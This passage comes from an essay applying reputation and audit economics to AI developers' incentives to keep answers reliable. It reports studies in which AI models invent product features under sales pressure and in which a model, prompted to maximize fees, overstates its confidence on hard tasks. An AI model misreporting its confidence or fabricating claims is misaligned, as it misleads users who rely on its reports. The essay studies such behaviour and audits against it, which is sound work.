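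[1 − *δ*(1 − *h*)] / (*δΔh*) = (1 − *δ*) / (*δΔh*) + *h* / *Δh*.

If a subscriber asks one question a month and leaves after any false answer, then with the example's figures, this comes to about 50 cents for impatience plus one dollar for the careful seller's own mistakes. A more patient seller needs less than 50 cents for impatience but still needs the full dollar for mistakes.

The game's payoffs are less favorable to trust than the running example's. In the game, being trusted is worth one unit a month to the developer and skimping saves one unit, while in the example the rent is nine times the saving. With failure rates of 0.6 and 0.8 percent, the ratio is 3, so noise would reduce the example's 9 dollars to 6 and trust would still hold.

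A developer is more likely to cut spending that prevents few errors. In an earlier variation on the example, the last 25 cents of reliability spending removed only 0.1 points of error, while 2 points remained. The ratio of remaining to removed errors is 20, so the developer needs a rent of more than 20 times 25 cents, or 5 dollars, to have any reason to keep that spending. The price elasticity from the card-payment study implied a rent of 4.35 dollars. At that rent, the developer would cut the last 25 cents even if its customers detected every error.

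### Missed errors and false alarms

Online auctions show the difference between unreported errors and undeserved complaints. *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments* (Dellarocas, 2003) models a site like eBay, where a seller decides how careful to be after the buyer has paid. Buyers rate each purchase as good or bad, and the site shows how many of the seller's recent ratings were bad. Careful sellers sometimes get bad ratings because parcels break or buyers misread descriptions.

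In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, the seller is always careful while its record is clean, and less often careful as bad ratings accumulate. Buyers expect this and bid less, which makes a bad rating costly. Even so, a seller that starts with a clean record earns less than it would if buyers could trust it to be careful. The difference per sale is the cost of being careful multiplied by *b*/(*B* − *b*), where *b* and *B* are now the chances of a bad purchase. The 2005 journal article that followed, *Reputation Mechanism Design in Online Trading Environments with Pure Moral Hazard*, relates this loss to the chance that cooperating sellers get "unfair" bad ratings.

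Dellarocas then allowed for buyers who don't leave ratings, which happened in about half of eBay's transactions at the time. If the site treats a missing rating as a good one, the seller can still earn as much as before, as long as buyers value quality highly enough compared with what it costs. The required ratio of value to cost doubles if buyers report only half of bad purchases. At the 5 percent detection rate estimated for everyday questions to AI models, it would rise twentyfold. Unlike missing ratings, bad ratings given to good purchases by mistake also reduce the most that the seller can earn.

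Customers of AI models sometimes catch false answers and sometimes reject true ones. Suppose subscribers detect 5 percent of false answers, but also wrongly conclude that one true answer in a thousand is false, and are equally likely to cancel in either case. Because a careful developer gives 49 true answers for every false one, the subscribers' rare mistakes raise the ratio from 1 to 2, and the developer's 9 dollars of rent fall to 7 rather than 8. If subscribers wrongly reject more than about seven true answers in a thousand, the ratio exceeds 9 and reputation can't deter skimping at all. People who dislike a true answer about a supplement or a political question could easily push the number that high on those subjects.

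Publishing more ratings does not necessarily solve this problem. Dellarocas found that a site showing only a seller's latest rating supports as much honest trade as one showing the seller's whole history. A later article, *How often should reputation mechanisms update a trader's reputation profile?* (2006), concludes that if sellers' profit margins are high enough, a site can do better by withholding ratings and publishing a summary after every few transactions.

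The two-by-two game shows why holding ratings back can help. Suppose customers in the starting case review the developer every two months and abandon it only if there was a failure in both months. A careful developer is much less likely to lose its customers this way, and its best average payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.75. But two failures in a row are so rare that the threat works only if the monthly interest rate is below about 0.015 percent. The developer must also not know how the first month went, because after a month without a failure it could skimp in the second without risking abandonment. An auction site can keep ratings secret for a while, but that isn't possible for failures reported in the newspapers.

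### Forgiving the normal number of complaints

Another way to protect careful sellers is to ignore complaints up to the level that they normally receive. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested this in a simulated marketplace where AI models wrote product listings for competing merchants. The models were under pressure to win sales, and even when told to be honest, they invented 63 to 80 percent of the features they added. The marketplace could not check these claims and saw only complaints. If *H* is the harm done by false claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, the complaint rate is

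*p*<sub>det</sub>*H* + *p*<sub>false</sub>(1 − *H*) + chance variation,

where *p*<sub>det</sub> is the probability that a misled buyer complains and *p*<sub>false</sub> is the probability that a satisfied buyer complains by mistake.

An honest merchant does no harm but still receives complaints at the rate *p*<sub>false</sub>. Honest merchants kept all their sales when the marketplace ignored complaint rates up to about 7.5 percent, somewhat above the roughly 5 percent they received. Without this forgiveness band, they kept only 91 percent of their sales when the researchers penalized merchants in proportion to their complaints, and 96 percent under three standard reputation formulas.

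A dishonest merchant could then tell just enough lies to stay within the forgiven range. The researchers calculated that the most harm a perfectly calculating merchant could do without a penalty was 0.023. This maximum rose to 0.088 if misled buyers complained only 30 percent of the time, and to 0.125 if satisfied buyers complained four times as often. The method stopped working when misled buyers were hardly more likely to complain than satisfied ones, which is the same condition that destroys trust in the two-by-two game.

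In the simulation, buyers also examine a trusted merchant's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues therefore increase the penalty as a merchant's reputation rises, because otherwise the most trusted merchants would face about 4.6 times less deterrence. They assumed the size of the drop in complaints instead of measuring it, and their formula generated the complaints. But a similar drop is plausible for AI, since someone who trusts a model probably checks fewer of its answers. If she catches fewer false answers but still makes mistaken complaints, a good reputation makes skimping harder to distinguish from bad luck.

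Forgiving some errors would work well for a subscriber who could check every answer. In the running example, if she canceled only after five false answers in a month, she would have a 5 percent chance of leaving a careful developer and a 37 percent chance of leaving a skimping one. The ratio *b*/(*B* − *b*) would be 0.16, compared with 7.5 if she canceled at the first false answer. Real subscribers detect about one error a year, so they can't apply this rule on their own. Someone would have to collect complaints from many subscribers and know how many a careful developer normally gets.

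### Models that state their own confidence

A model could help customers recognize bad luck by reporting its confidence in an answer. If an answer given with 85 percent confidence turns out to be wrong, the customer had fair warning. But Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) show in *The Confidence Game* that rewarding a model for being used creates an incentive for it to misstate its confidence.

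In their game, a user has a series of tasks. She can do each one herself, which takes effort but always works, or pay an AI agent a fee to attempt it. The agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, then reports high or low confidence. Some agents always report truthfully, while others say whatever earns the most in fees, and the user doesn't know which kind she has. She finds out whether the agent would have succeeded only if she gives it the task.

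Arghal and colleagues prove that there is no equilibrium in which the fee-seeking agents report honestly. If the user believed every report, she would take high confidence to mean a high chance of success and attribute any failure to bad luck. An agent facing a hard task could then report high confidence, collect the fee, fail, and lose none of her trust. Every fee-seeking agent would do this, so the user would be wrong to believe the reports.

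A good reputation makes the problem worse, because the more the user trusts the agent, the more readily she blames a failure on luck. A trusted agent can therefore overstate its confidence more often. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, the agent reports high confidence on every hard task, however much it cares about future fees.

The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, a freely available OpenAI model, and told it the true chance of success on each task, which was either 85 percent (easy) or 15 percent (hard). They asked it for 4,000 reports, varying the user's trust and the weight on future payment. It reported high confidence on 98 percent of the easy tasks and 56 percent of the hard ones. The model exaggerated less than the theory predicts. In settings where the theory predicts high confidence on every hard task, the model reported it on about 72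 percent, partly because it underestimated how likely the user was to believe it.

The prompt described the model as a "strategic" agent whose signal need not match the truth, and told it to maximize its payoff. The experiment therefore shows how the model behaves when asked to pursue fees, but gives little evidence of how it would behave under ordinary instructions. A developer could create a similar incentive without such a prompt, for example by training a model on the approval of users who prefer confident answers.

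The model also exaggerated when it had to judge its chances of answering real mathematics questions correctly. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points in the game. Its confidence also became less informative in the game, as the average difference in confidence between correct and incorrect answers fell from 0.285 to 0.139. Among answers it rated at 0.90 or above, the share that were correct fell from 87 to 74 percent.

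Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who trusted the model's reports in the main experiment would lose 68 percent of what she could gain by delegating tasks to an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the agent exaggerated, 71 percent of that loss would remain, because the agent reports high confidence on both easy and hard tasks and she could not use those reports to tell them apart.

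The game has only two rounds, so the user sees at most one result before the agent's final report. Over a longer relationship, she could keep count of the agent's successes and failures. Suppose an able agent, one for which four in five tasks are easy, exaggerated as often as the model did. It would succeed on about 76 percent of the tasks it marked as high confidence, compared with 85 percent for an honest agent. She could not detect that difference from one failure or ten tasks, but she could from several hundred.

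## Checking whether a good reputation lasts

A customer with a record of several hundred answers from an AI developer would know a lot about the developer, so one more false answer would hardly change her opinion. A developer with a long, good record may therefore have less reason to be careful than one that is still earning trust.

In the models so far, customers trust the developer because they know it would lose some of them if it skimped on care. After ten careful years, they have no more reason to expect care than they had on the first day. Most people, though, assume that a company with a good record is probably careful.

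Economists represent this idea by supposing that there are two types of developer: a committed type that never skimps, perhaps because its founders care more about accuracy than about money, and a profit-seeking type that skimps whenever doing so is profitable. Customers can't see a developer's type, so they begin with some probability that it is committed and revise that probability as news arrives. This probability is the developer's reputation. A profit-seeking developer may then be careful to pass for a committed one.

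### How a small chance of commitment builds trust

The committed type can matter even if customers think it very unlikely. In the two-by-two game, customers rely on the answers if they think the developer is at least as likely to invest in reliability as to skimp. Suppose for now that they can see what it spent each month, and that they think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is committed. In any month when they don't rely on the answers, they must think it will probably skimp. If it invests anyway, their estimate of the chance that it is committed at least doubles. After nine such months the estimate is above 51 percent, and from then on customers always rely on the answers.

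A profit-seeking developer that invests every month therefore waits at most nine months for trust. With a discount factor of 0.99, it earns at least 1.83 units a month on average, compared with 1 unit if trust never develops.

*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1992) extends this reasoning to noisy signals. It proves that a sufficiently patient player earns about as much as it could by publicly committing to the policy of its choice, as long as the signals eventually distinguish one policy from another. In the two-by-two game, when failures make the news in 1 percent of careful months and 3 percent of skimping ones, a developer motivated only by the threat of losing customers can earn an average of at most 1.5 units, while a very patient developer with some chance of being committed can expect nearly 2.

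A developer would earn more by committing to invest slightly more than half the time than by committing to perfect care. Customers would still rely on it, and it would earn 3 units instead of 2 in the months when it skimped, for an average of almost 2.5. If customers think that such a developer might exist, a profit-seeking developer would most like to resemble it.

The patience required is enormous when the news is this noisy. Mailath and Samuelson explain a way to calculate it that uses relative entropy, a measure of how badly someone mispredicts events. Suppose customers distrust a developer that is in fact investing. They think it at least as likely to skimp as to invest, so they expect a failure with a probability of 2 percent or more, when the true probability is 1 percent. Their misprediction each month is then at least

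0.01 × ln(0.01/0.02) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.98) = 0.0031.

The expected total of these mispredictions over all future months can't exceed −ln *μ*, where *μ* is the initial probability of the committed type. If *μ* is one in ten, the limit is 2.3, which allows about 740 months of distrust, so a perfectly careful developer might have to wait more than 60 years for trust. To be sure of earning more than the 1 unit it gets without trust, it would need a monthly interest rate below about 0.07 percent. Fudenberg and Levine's result therefore doesn't guarantee more than that 1 unit to a developer with a discount factor of 0.99, although such a developer may still do well.

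The result also requires customers to keep receiving evidence about a developer they distrust. Mailath and Samuelson describe a game in which a customer who doesn't buy learns nothing about the seller's effort. The seller may never make a sale, even if the customer thinks it might be committed to high effort. Similarly, a new AI developer with no users can't show anyone that its answers are reliable.

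### Why settled trust invites small cuts

Cripps and colleagues proved that under noisy monitoring, a profit-seeking developer can't keep its reputation forever if careful developers sometimes fail too and care isn't already in the developer's short-run interest. Customers eventually become almost certain that the developer is the profit-seeking type.

The proof is by contradiction. It assumes that after many years customers still think the developer may be committed. If a profit-seeking developer behaved differently from a committed one, customers would have enough evidence by then to tell which type they faced. They must therefore believe that a profit-seeking developer would be just as careful, so they rely on the answers whatever next month's news is. The developer can work this out, and it skimps because it has nothing to gain from being careful. But then the two types behave differently,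 which contradicts the customers' belief.

The two-by-two game shows how the incentive weakens as customers become surer of the developer. Suppose customers assume that a profit-seeking developer skimps every month, which makes a failure three times as likely as with a committed one. If they are 50 percent sure that the developer is committed, a failure cuts that figure to 25 percent. If they are 99 percent sure, a failure cuts it only to 97 percent, and it would take five failures in quick succession to bring it below half.

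Skimping adds only 2 percentage points to the chance of a failure. One month of skimping therefore lowers the developer's reputation by an average of 0.51 percentage points when it is at 50 percent, but by only 0.04 points when it is at 99 percent. The developer saves the same amount of money in both cases. Once customers are confident that a developer is careful, each month of skimping barely lowers its reputation. But if the developer skimps for many years, customers can distinguish its failure rate from a careful developer's.

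Customers can't prevent this by expecting every developer to invest. If they were certain that even a profit-seeking developer would invest this month, they would learn nothing about its type from a failure. A developer whose sales depended only on its reputation would then lose nothing by failing, so it would have no reason to invest.

A reputation can last if customers see exactly what the developer does, because a single lapse then shows them what kind of developer it is and ends their trust. It can also last if the developer would behave well even without a reputation to protect. A company whose own engineers rely on its model to write code has a reason to keep the code accurate even if no customer ever checks it. Its reputation for good code could last indefinitely, but its reputation for good medical answers would not, because the company doesn't rely on those answers itself.

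AI customers mostly keep their opinions to themselves, so a developer can't tell directly how much each of them trusts it. That leaves the developer unsure when it can safely put less effort into accuracy, but *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) shows that this uncertainty doesn't protect customers forever. If customers keep acting as though they were convinced, the developer eventually becomes confident that they are. The result holds even if the same customers stay for the whole relationship.

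Fudenberg and Levine's optimistic result and this pessimistic one are both correct. Fudenberg and Levine fix the customers' initial belief and consider a developer patient enough to profit from it, whereas Cripps and colleagues fix the developer's patience and let time pass. As customers grow more certain that the developer is profit-seeking, it needs more patience for rebuilding trust to be worthwhile, and eventually it doesn't have enough.

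A developer may care little about this when it starts out. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the profit it earns after month 350 makes up only 3 percent of the present value of all its profit. But customers in month 351 will care about false answers as much as today's customers do.

### How fast customers learn

The theorem sets no date by which a reputation must fail, but a short calculation shows how fast customers learn if a developer skimps every month. Suppose the developer is either careful or skimping, and customers initially think the two are equally likely. Their odds, the probability that it is careful divided by the probability that it skimps, then start at 1.

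A failure has a probability of 1 percent with a careful developer and 3 percent with a skimping one, so each failure multiplies the odds by 1/3. A month without a failure multiplies them by 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions. Since this developer does skimp, the logarithm of the odds changes each month by an average of

0.03 × ln(1/3) + 0.97 × ln(0.99/0.97) = −0.0330 + 0.0198 = −0.0132.

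A 1 in 100 probability that the developer is careful means odds of 1/99, which have a natural logarithm of −4.595. The reputation therefore takes about 4.595/0.0132, or roughly 350 months (29 years), to fall that far. In that time, a skimping developer has about ten publicized failures and a careful one has three or four.

Luck matters a lot because there are so few failures. After a developer has skimped constantly for 350 months, there is still about a 10 percent chance that customers think it is probably careful.

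If newspapers report a tenth as many failures, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.3 percent. The average monthly change is then

0.003 × ln(1/3) + 0.997 × ln(0.999/0.997) = −0.0013,

and the same fall takes about 3,500 months, or 295 years. The table adds cases in which false alarms blur the news and in which subscribers learn from their own experience. In the running example, a subscriber who detects 5 percent of false answers catches an average of 0.1 a month from a careful developer and 0.2 from one that skimps.

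| What customers observe each month | Careful developer | Skimping developer | Months from even odds to 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicized failures | 1% chance | 3% chance | 350 |
| Publicity ten times rarer | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3,500 |
| Rarer publicity plus false alarms | 0.6% | 0.8% | 15,000 |
| One subscriber's own detected errors | 0.1 errors | 0.2 errors | 119 |
| Detected errors pooled by 100 subscribers | 10 errors | 20 errors | About 1 |

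Most subscribers would cancel for other reasons long before the ten years in the fourth row were up. Pooling evidence works much faster because 100 people gather it 100 times as quickly as one person, provided they all know how many errors a careful developer's customers would find.

A developer that skimps only occasionally is even harder to catch. If it skimps in one month out of four, it has a publicized failure in 1.5 percent of months. Even customers who knew exactly what pattern to look for would need about 4,200 months to reach the same certainty.

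When customers learn slowly, a developer's good reputation lasts longer but is no more deserved. The developer could skimp for decades while most customers thought well of it. On these figures, whether a reputation lasts forever matters much less to an AI customer than whether the developer has any reason to be careful in the meantime.

### What renews a reputation

The theorem assumes that a developer's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that a realistic model of lasting reputations needs some way for uncertainty about types to be "continually replenished". In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a regular customer who has an unusually bad meal at a restaurant may well suspect that something has changed, such as the chef. The bad meal then affects the customer's opinion more than it would if the restaurant could not change.

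They built this idea into a model in 2001. A competent firm tries to show customers that it is not an inept one, which never makes an effort. Each month there is a small chance that a new firm takes over without customers noticing. Customers know this can happen, so they can never be completely sure which kind of firm they are dealing with.

Suppose a change comes once in 100 months on average, and half of the newcomers are careful. A reputation can then never exceed 99.5 percent, and a failure at that level lowers it by about 1 percentage point. If a change comes once a year on average, the limit is 95.8 percent, and a failure at that level lowers the reputation by about 7 points. Frequent changes keep customers alert, so a developer with an excellent record loses more when it fails.

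Similarly, in Bengt Holmström's 1999 model of reputation, a seller's ability changes over time, and the seller works hard to make it look greater than it is. If ability never changed, customers would eventually learn it and the seller would have no further reason to impress them.

Old evidence is also less useful when a developer's management can change. Mailath and Samuelson describe a result by Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson that sets a minimum payoff for a developer whose type may change. Suppose one newcomer in ten is committed, a change comes once in 100 months, and the discount factor is 0.99. If customers can see what the developer spends, it can always expect to average at least 1.77 units a month in the two-by-two game, however bad its record. If they see only the news, with failure rates of 1 and 3 percent, the result guarantees nothing at this discount factor,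 however rare changes are. Even an extremely patient developer then gets a guarantee only if changes come less often than about once in 320 months, because customers need time to learn about one management before another replaces it.

A company can release a new model without changing its type. Its type is how much it is willing to spend on reliability when nobody is looking, and the same managers may make the same choice for every model they release. Customers also know when a release happens, whereas in these theories they can't see when a change occurs.

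Staff changes fit the theory better. If a developer lost half of the team that tests its answers, few subscribers would hear about it, and the effect might appear only in the next model. Customers can see a new owner or a sale of shares to the public, but not how it affects the reliability budget. Customers who know that such changes happen should treat an unexpected run of errors as possible evidence of a new policy, even from a company they have trusted for years.

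### Good news and bad news

The theories so far assume that a developer must choose to be careful again every month. In practice reliability lasts for a while, because the data that a developer cleans this month will improve the model's answers until it replaces the model. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2010), in *Reputation for Quality*, analyze this case. (The study later appeared as a journal article in 2013.) In their model, a firm's product has either high or low quality, and its reputation is the probability that customers assign to high quality. From time to time a technology shock makes the old quality obsolete, and the firm's investment at that moment determines the new one. The firm invests if

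*λΔ* > *c*,

where *λ* is the rate at which shocks arrive, *Δ* is the extra value to the firm of having a high-quality product, and *c* is the cost of investing.

How much a firm gains from high quality depends on how customers learn about it. Suppose they learn from good news that only a high-quality product can produce, such as a successful drug trial. The news raises the firm's reputation to 100 percent, so a firm at 20 percent gains 80 points and a firm at 90 percent gains only 10. Firms with poor reputations therefore have the most reason to invest in quality, and a firm stops investing once its reputation passes a certain level.

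With bad news the incentives are reversed. If only a low-quality product can fail spectacularly, a failure reduces the firm's reputation to zero. A firm with a reputation of 90 percent loses 90 points and a firm at 20 percent loses only 20, so firms with good reputations work hard to maintain quality and firms with poor ones stop trying. Customers' low expectations then help to keep a distrusted firm down. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point to a study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu, who found, as the bad-news model predicts, that a seller who receives negative feedback becomes more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site.

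Customers of AI models learn mostly from bad news, because a false answer can stand out but people rarely remark on yet another true one. When a model solves a famous problem, that is good news about its ability but weak evidence about whether its answers about supplements are true.

However, careful developers give false answers too, so an ordinary false answer is not like the spectacular failure in the pure bad-news model. In the two-by-two game, the average damage from a month of skimping is 0.13 percentage points for a reputation of 10 percent, 0.51 points at 50 percent and 0.04 points at 99 percent. The incentive to be careful is strongest for middling reputations because customers with a low opinion of the developer expect failures and those with a very high opinion excuse them.

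Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn show that when learning is noisy and investment is cheap, there is an equilibrium in which the firm invests in quality below some level of reputation and skimps above it. This is essentially the only equilibrium if customers also get some good news or a steady stream of reports, as they do about AI. A distrusted firm keeps investing because its reputation will drift up into the range where quality pays, while a firm with a reputation near 100 percent can't expect to move into that range.

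A spectacular error, such as Cursor's support bot inventing a company policy, is close to proof that a developer is careless, because a careful developer would rarely let it happen. The best-known developers have the most to lose from such errors. A trusted developer therefore has good reason to prevent embarrassing errors but much less reason to prevent plausible ones that its customers would forgive.

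The speed of AI development also affects these incentives. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that when quality becomes obsolete very quickly, investment disappears in the pure good-news case, because customers' expectations then affect the firm's reputation much more than anything they learn. In the pure bad-news case, firms with good reputations can keep investing. A developer that replaces its models every few months would therefore have little reason to make them reliable if its reputation depended on occasional successes.

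### Customers who stop checking

Customers decide how closely to check a developer's answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs a subscriber 5 dollars on average, and checking one takes 15 cents' worth of her time. If she is sure that the developer skimps, she expects 4 percent of its answers to be false, and a check is worth 20 cents to her. If she is sure that it is careful, a check is worth only 10 cents. She therefore stops checking once she thinks the developer is more likely to be careful than not. After that, she learns only from errors that come to light on their own, and a developer that knows this can skimp at less risk.

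Qingmin Liu's 2011 model, in which customers must pay to find out about a seller's past, produces cycles of this kind. In a simple version by Mailath and Samuelson, based on the two-by-two game, each month's customers see only what the developer did the month before. After a careful month they rely on it, and a profit-seeking developer takes advantage of this by skimping. After a month of skimping they know it is profit-seeking and rely on it only about half the time, while it is careful half the time to win them back. At a discount factor of 0.99, the developer is careful in only a third of months and still earns an average of 1.99 units, almost as much as if it were always careful and always trusted.

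The cycle continues because each new customer sees too little of the past to recognize the pattern. The cycle also requires customers to believe that at least half of all developers are committed, though Liu's full model does not need that assumption.

Even customers who remember the whole record can misread it. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Philippe Jehiel and Larry Samuelson in which customers assume that each type of developer skimps at a constant average rate. They count careful months and lapses but ignore their order. A patient developer takes care until its record is just good enough for customers to rely on it. It then skimps whenever its record can absorb another lapse, and takes care again before customers stop relying on it. They never discover its type, because they assume a fixed rate of skimping and the developer keeps adjusting its rate.

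### What happened to the credit rating agencies

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors may not discover for years whether a grade was right, and even a sound borrower sometimes defaults. The agencies are therefore a good historical test of whether reputation can keep the sellers of hard-to-check information truthful. In 1996 *The Economist* argued that "market forces should make rating agencies careful of their good names" (quoted in Mariano, 2008, *Do Reputational Concerns Lead to Reliable Ratings?*).

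Jeon and Lovo (2013) survey the history of credit rating agencies in *Credit Rating Industry*. John Moody began rating railroad bonds in 1909 and sold the ratings to investors. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, partly because photocopiers let investors share rating books without paying. An issuer could learn its likely rating in advance and choose not to proceed.

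By the 2000s the agencies were rating securities that banks had assembled from many loans, including subprime mortgages to risky borrowers. About 60 percent of these securities received AAA, the highest grade, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds. In 2007 Fitch, one of the three large agencies, used a model that assumed constantly rising house prices and would have broken down if prices had fallen 2 percent. When prices did fall, Moody's downgraded 36,346 slices of these securities. The major agencies still rated Lehman Brothers a sound investment on the morning it declared bankruptcy.

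Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, explain how this could happen using a model with two types of rating agency. A committed agency always rates truthfully, while a profit-seeking one gives whichever rating earns it the most. An agency earns no fee for a bad rating, because the project then doesn't go ahead. As its reputation improves, it can charge more for good ratings, so giving a dishonest one also becomes more profitable.

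They conclude that reputation keeps a rating agency truthful only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it inflates ratings every time. Trust also makes skimping more attractive in the noisy version of Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model.

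An invented example shows why the source of income matters. Suppose an honest agency earns 100 dollars a month, including 5 from complex products, and could double those 5 by also approving bad products. If exposure would cost it all its future income, then at a monthly discount factor of 0.99 it stays honest as long as a month of lax approvals has at least a 0.05 percent chance of being exposed. If complex products bring in 50 of the 100 dollars, the chance must be at least 0.5 percent. For its medical answers, a developer of a general AI assistant is like the agency that earns 5 dollars from complex products, because carelessness would save it little and put its whole business at risk. A company that sells only medical answers is more like the agency that earns 50.

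Mathis and colleagues also found that, other things being equal, the share of subprime mortgage securities that the three agencies rated AAA rose over eight years. This supports their model but doesn't prove bad faith, because agencies that sincerely expected house prices to keep rising would also have given more AAA ratings. Investors also had difficulty telling an honest mistake from a lax rating. Mariano notes an earlier model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in which an adviser exploits this difficulty, misleading people while keeping some credibility because they may put its errors down to bad luck.

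According to Jeon and Lovo, theories of rating agencies suggest that reputation produces truthful ratings only if good ratings do not pay much better than bad ones and the agency's own information is fairly accurate. The agency's reputation for truthfulness must also not be too strong already, and the agency must not be in too much of a hurry to build one. A newcomer that must win customers' confidence quickly or close has little reason to report what it knows. An AI startup that needs a good reputation before its next round of funding is in a similar position.

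Bar-Isaac and Joel Shapiro (2010), in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, find that rating agencies are more likely to issue inaccurate ratings in booms than in recessions. The effect is stronger when booms tend to be followed by recessions and weaker when they tend to last. An AI developer that expected the current boom to end would likewise have more reason to put immediate profits ahead of its reputation.

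Mariano shows that a rating agency's concern for its reputation can distort its ratings even without a conflict of interest. In her model, a project with a bad rating gets no funding, so nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. A single agency that doubts its own judgment may therefore give bad ratings to projects that are probably good. An AI model that tells a user to consult a doctor is similarly hard to prove wrong, so a developer worried about its reputation may prefer caution to a useful answer. When two agencies compete in the model, they instead give too many good ratings, because each needs visible successes to keep its customers.

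The evidence on competition is mixed. Jeon and Lovo cite one study in which Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher and less informative ratings as Fitch became a serious rival. In another, Standard & Poor's applied stricter standards than the existing agency when it began rating insurance companies. Having more AI developers will therefore not necessarily make them more truthful.

The largest credit rating agencies remained very powerful after the 2008 financial crisis destroyed their reputations. US bank regulators had required ratings for some bond purchases since 1936, and many later rules also relied on them, so issuers needed a rating whether or not investors believed it. The government approved seven new agencies between 2003 and 2008, but they barely reduced the big three's dominance. No comparable rule guarantees customers to AI developers, so they should lose more business after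 a similar loss of trust. That would change if regulators or insurers required professionals to use AI systems from a short approved list.

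## Adding audits

An approved list of AI systems would be only as reliable as the checks behind it. Customers catch few false answers, but an auditor can look for them directly, including those no customer noticed.

In a truthfulness audit, an independent party randomly samples a developer's answers to real customers and has experts check the sample. It then compares the share of false answers with the share expected from a careful developer. The sample comes from ordinary use, so the developer can't prepare for it as it could for a fixed public test.

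### How many answers to check

An audit can go wrong by failing a careful developer that had bad luck or by passing one that skimped. Statisticians call the chance of failing a careful developer the false positive rate, and the chance of failing one that skimped the power of the test. They often accept a false positive rate of 5 percent and a power of 80 percent. If a careful developer's error rate is *p*₀ and a skimping developer's is *p*₁, the auditor then needs about

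*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

answers. The constants 1.645 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 and 80 percent.

In the running example, the auditor has to distinguish an error rate of 4 percent from one of 2 percent, which takes a sample of about 390 answers. The sample would contain about 8 false answers if the developer is careful and 16 if it skimps, and the auditor fails any developer with 13 or more. If checking an answer took an hour of expert time at 100 dollars, the sample would cost 39,000 dollars, which the developer saves in about three hours of skimping.

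Audits get harder as models improve. To tell an error rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.2 percent, the auditor needs about 4,000 answers, because errors are ten times rarer. Small reductions in error are much harder to detect. In an earlier variation on the example, the last 25 cents of reliability spending lowered the error rate only from 2.1 percent to 2 percent, and an auditor would need about 123,000 answers to tell those rates apart.

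The auditor also has to know what a careful developer's error rate would be. Suppose one developer's customers ask harder questions than most, so 3 percent of its answers are false even with full spending. An auditor who expected 2 percent would fail that developer about 42 percent of the time. Putting the same questions to several developers' models would show how hard the questions are, but the comparison would be too lenient if all the developers skimped.

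Mistakes by the experts matter even more. If they wrongly mark 3 percent of true answers as false, a careful developer seems to have an error rate of 4.9 percent and fails the audit about 95 percent of the time. An auditor who knows how often the experts make this mistake can correct for it, but then needs about 860 answers instead of 390. Rechecking the answers marked false, as in a study of the detection rate, would remove most of the problem with little extra work.

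An auditor can keep asking questions until the evidence is strong enough, instead of fixing the sample size in advance. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes an audit for a different kind of cheating, in which a provider charges for more tokens than its model produced. The auditor sends the provider one question after another and compares each reported token count with an estimate of what the model would normally use. After each answer, the auditor multiplies a running score by a factor above 1 if the count looks too high and below 1 if it looks too low. The auditor accuses the provider when the score reaches 20. An honest provider has at most a 5 percent chance of ever being accused. In experiments with several freely available models, the test caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers.

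The same method works for false answers. In the running example, each false answer would double the score, because a skimping developer is twice as likely to give one, and each true answer would multiply it by 0.98. For a developer with a 4 percent error rate, the score would reach 20 after roughly 400 answers on average, so the auditor saves little. If the error rate had risen to 10 percent, it would take about 65. Overbilling is quicker to detect than ordinary skimping because the auditor can compare every bill with an estimate, whereas 96 of every 100 answers from the skimping developer are true.

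### What a failed audit must cost

An audit deters skimping only if failing it is expensive. Let *a* be the chance of an audit in any month, *P* the power, *F* the false positive rate and *L* the developer's loss when it fails. With *N* subscribers and reliability spending of *c* dollars each, skimping doesn't pay if

*a*(*P* − *F*)*L* ≥ *cN*.

The false positive rate reduces the left side because a careful developer also fails some audits. Only the extra chance of failing that comes from carelessness gives the developer a reason to be careful.

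In the example, skimping saves 10 million dollars a month. If the developer has a one in twelve chance of being audited each month, or one audit a year on average, the loss from failing must be at least 10 million / (1/12 × 0.75), or 160 million dollars, to deter skimping. The table compares this audit with some alternatives. The last column shows how much a careful developer would lose per month, on average, from failing through bad luck if the loss were set at this minimum for each audit.

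| Audit | Loss needed to deter skimping | Cost of bad luck to a careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| 390 answers, yearly on average | $160 million | $0.67 million a month |
| 1,050 answers, yearly on average (95% power, 1% false positives) | $128 million | $0.11 million a month |
| 390 answers, every month | $13 million | $0.67 million a month |
| 390 answers, yearly on average, when the developer cuts only the last 25 cents | $1.4 billion | $6 million a month |

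In the last row, the developer saves only 2.5 million dollars a month, but its chance of failing also rises little, from 5 to about 7 percent. A loss large enough to deter that cut would cost a careful developer more than the cut saves. Audits of this size can therefore keep a developer from abandoning its reliability program but not from trimming it.

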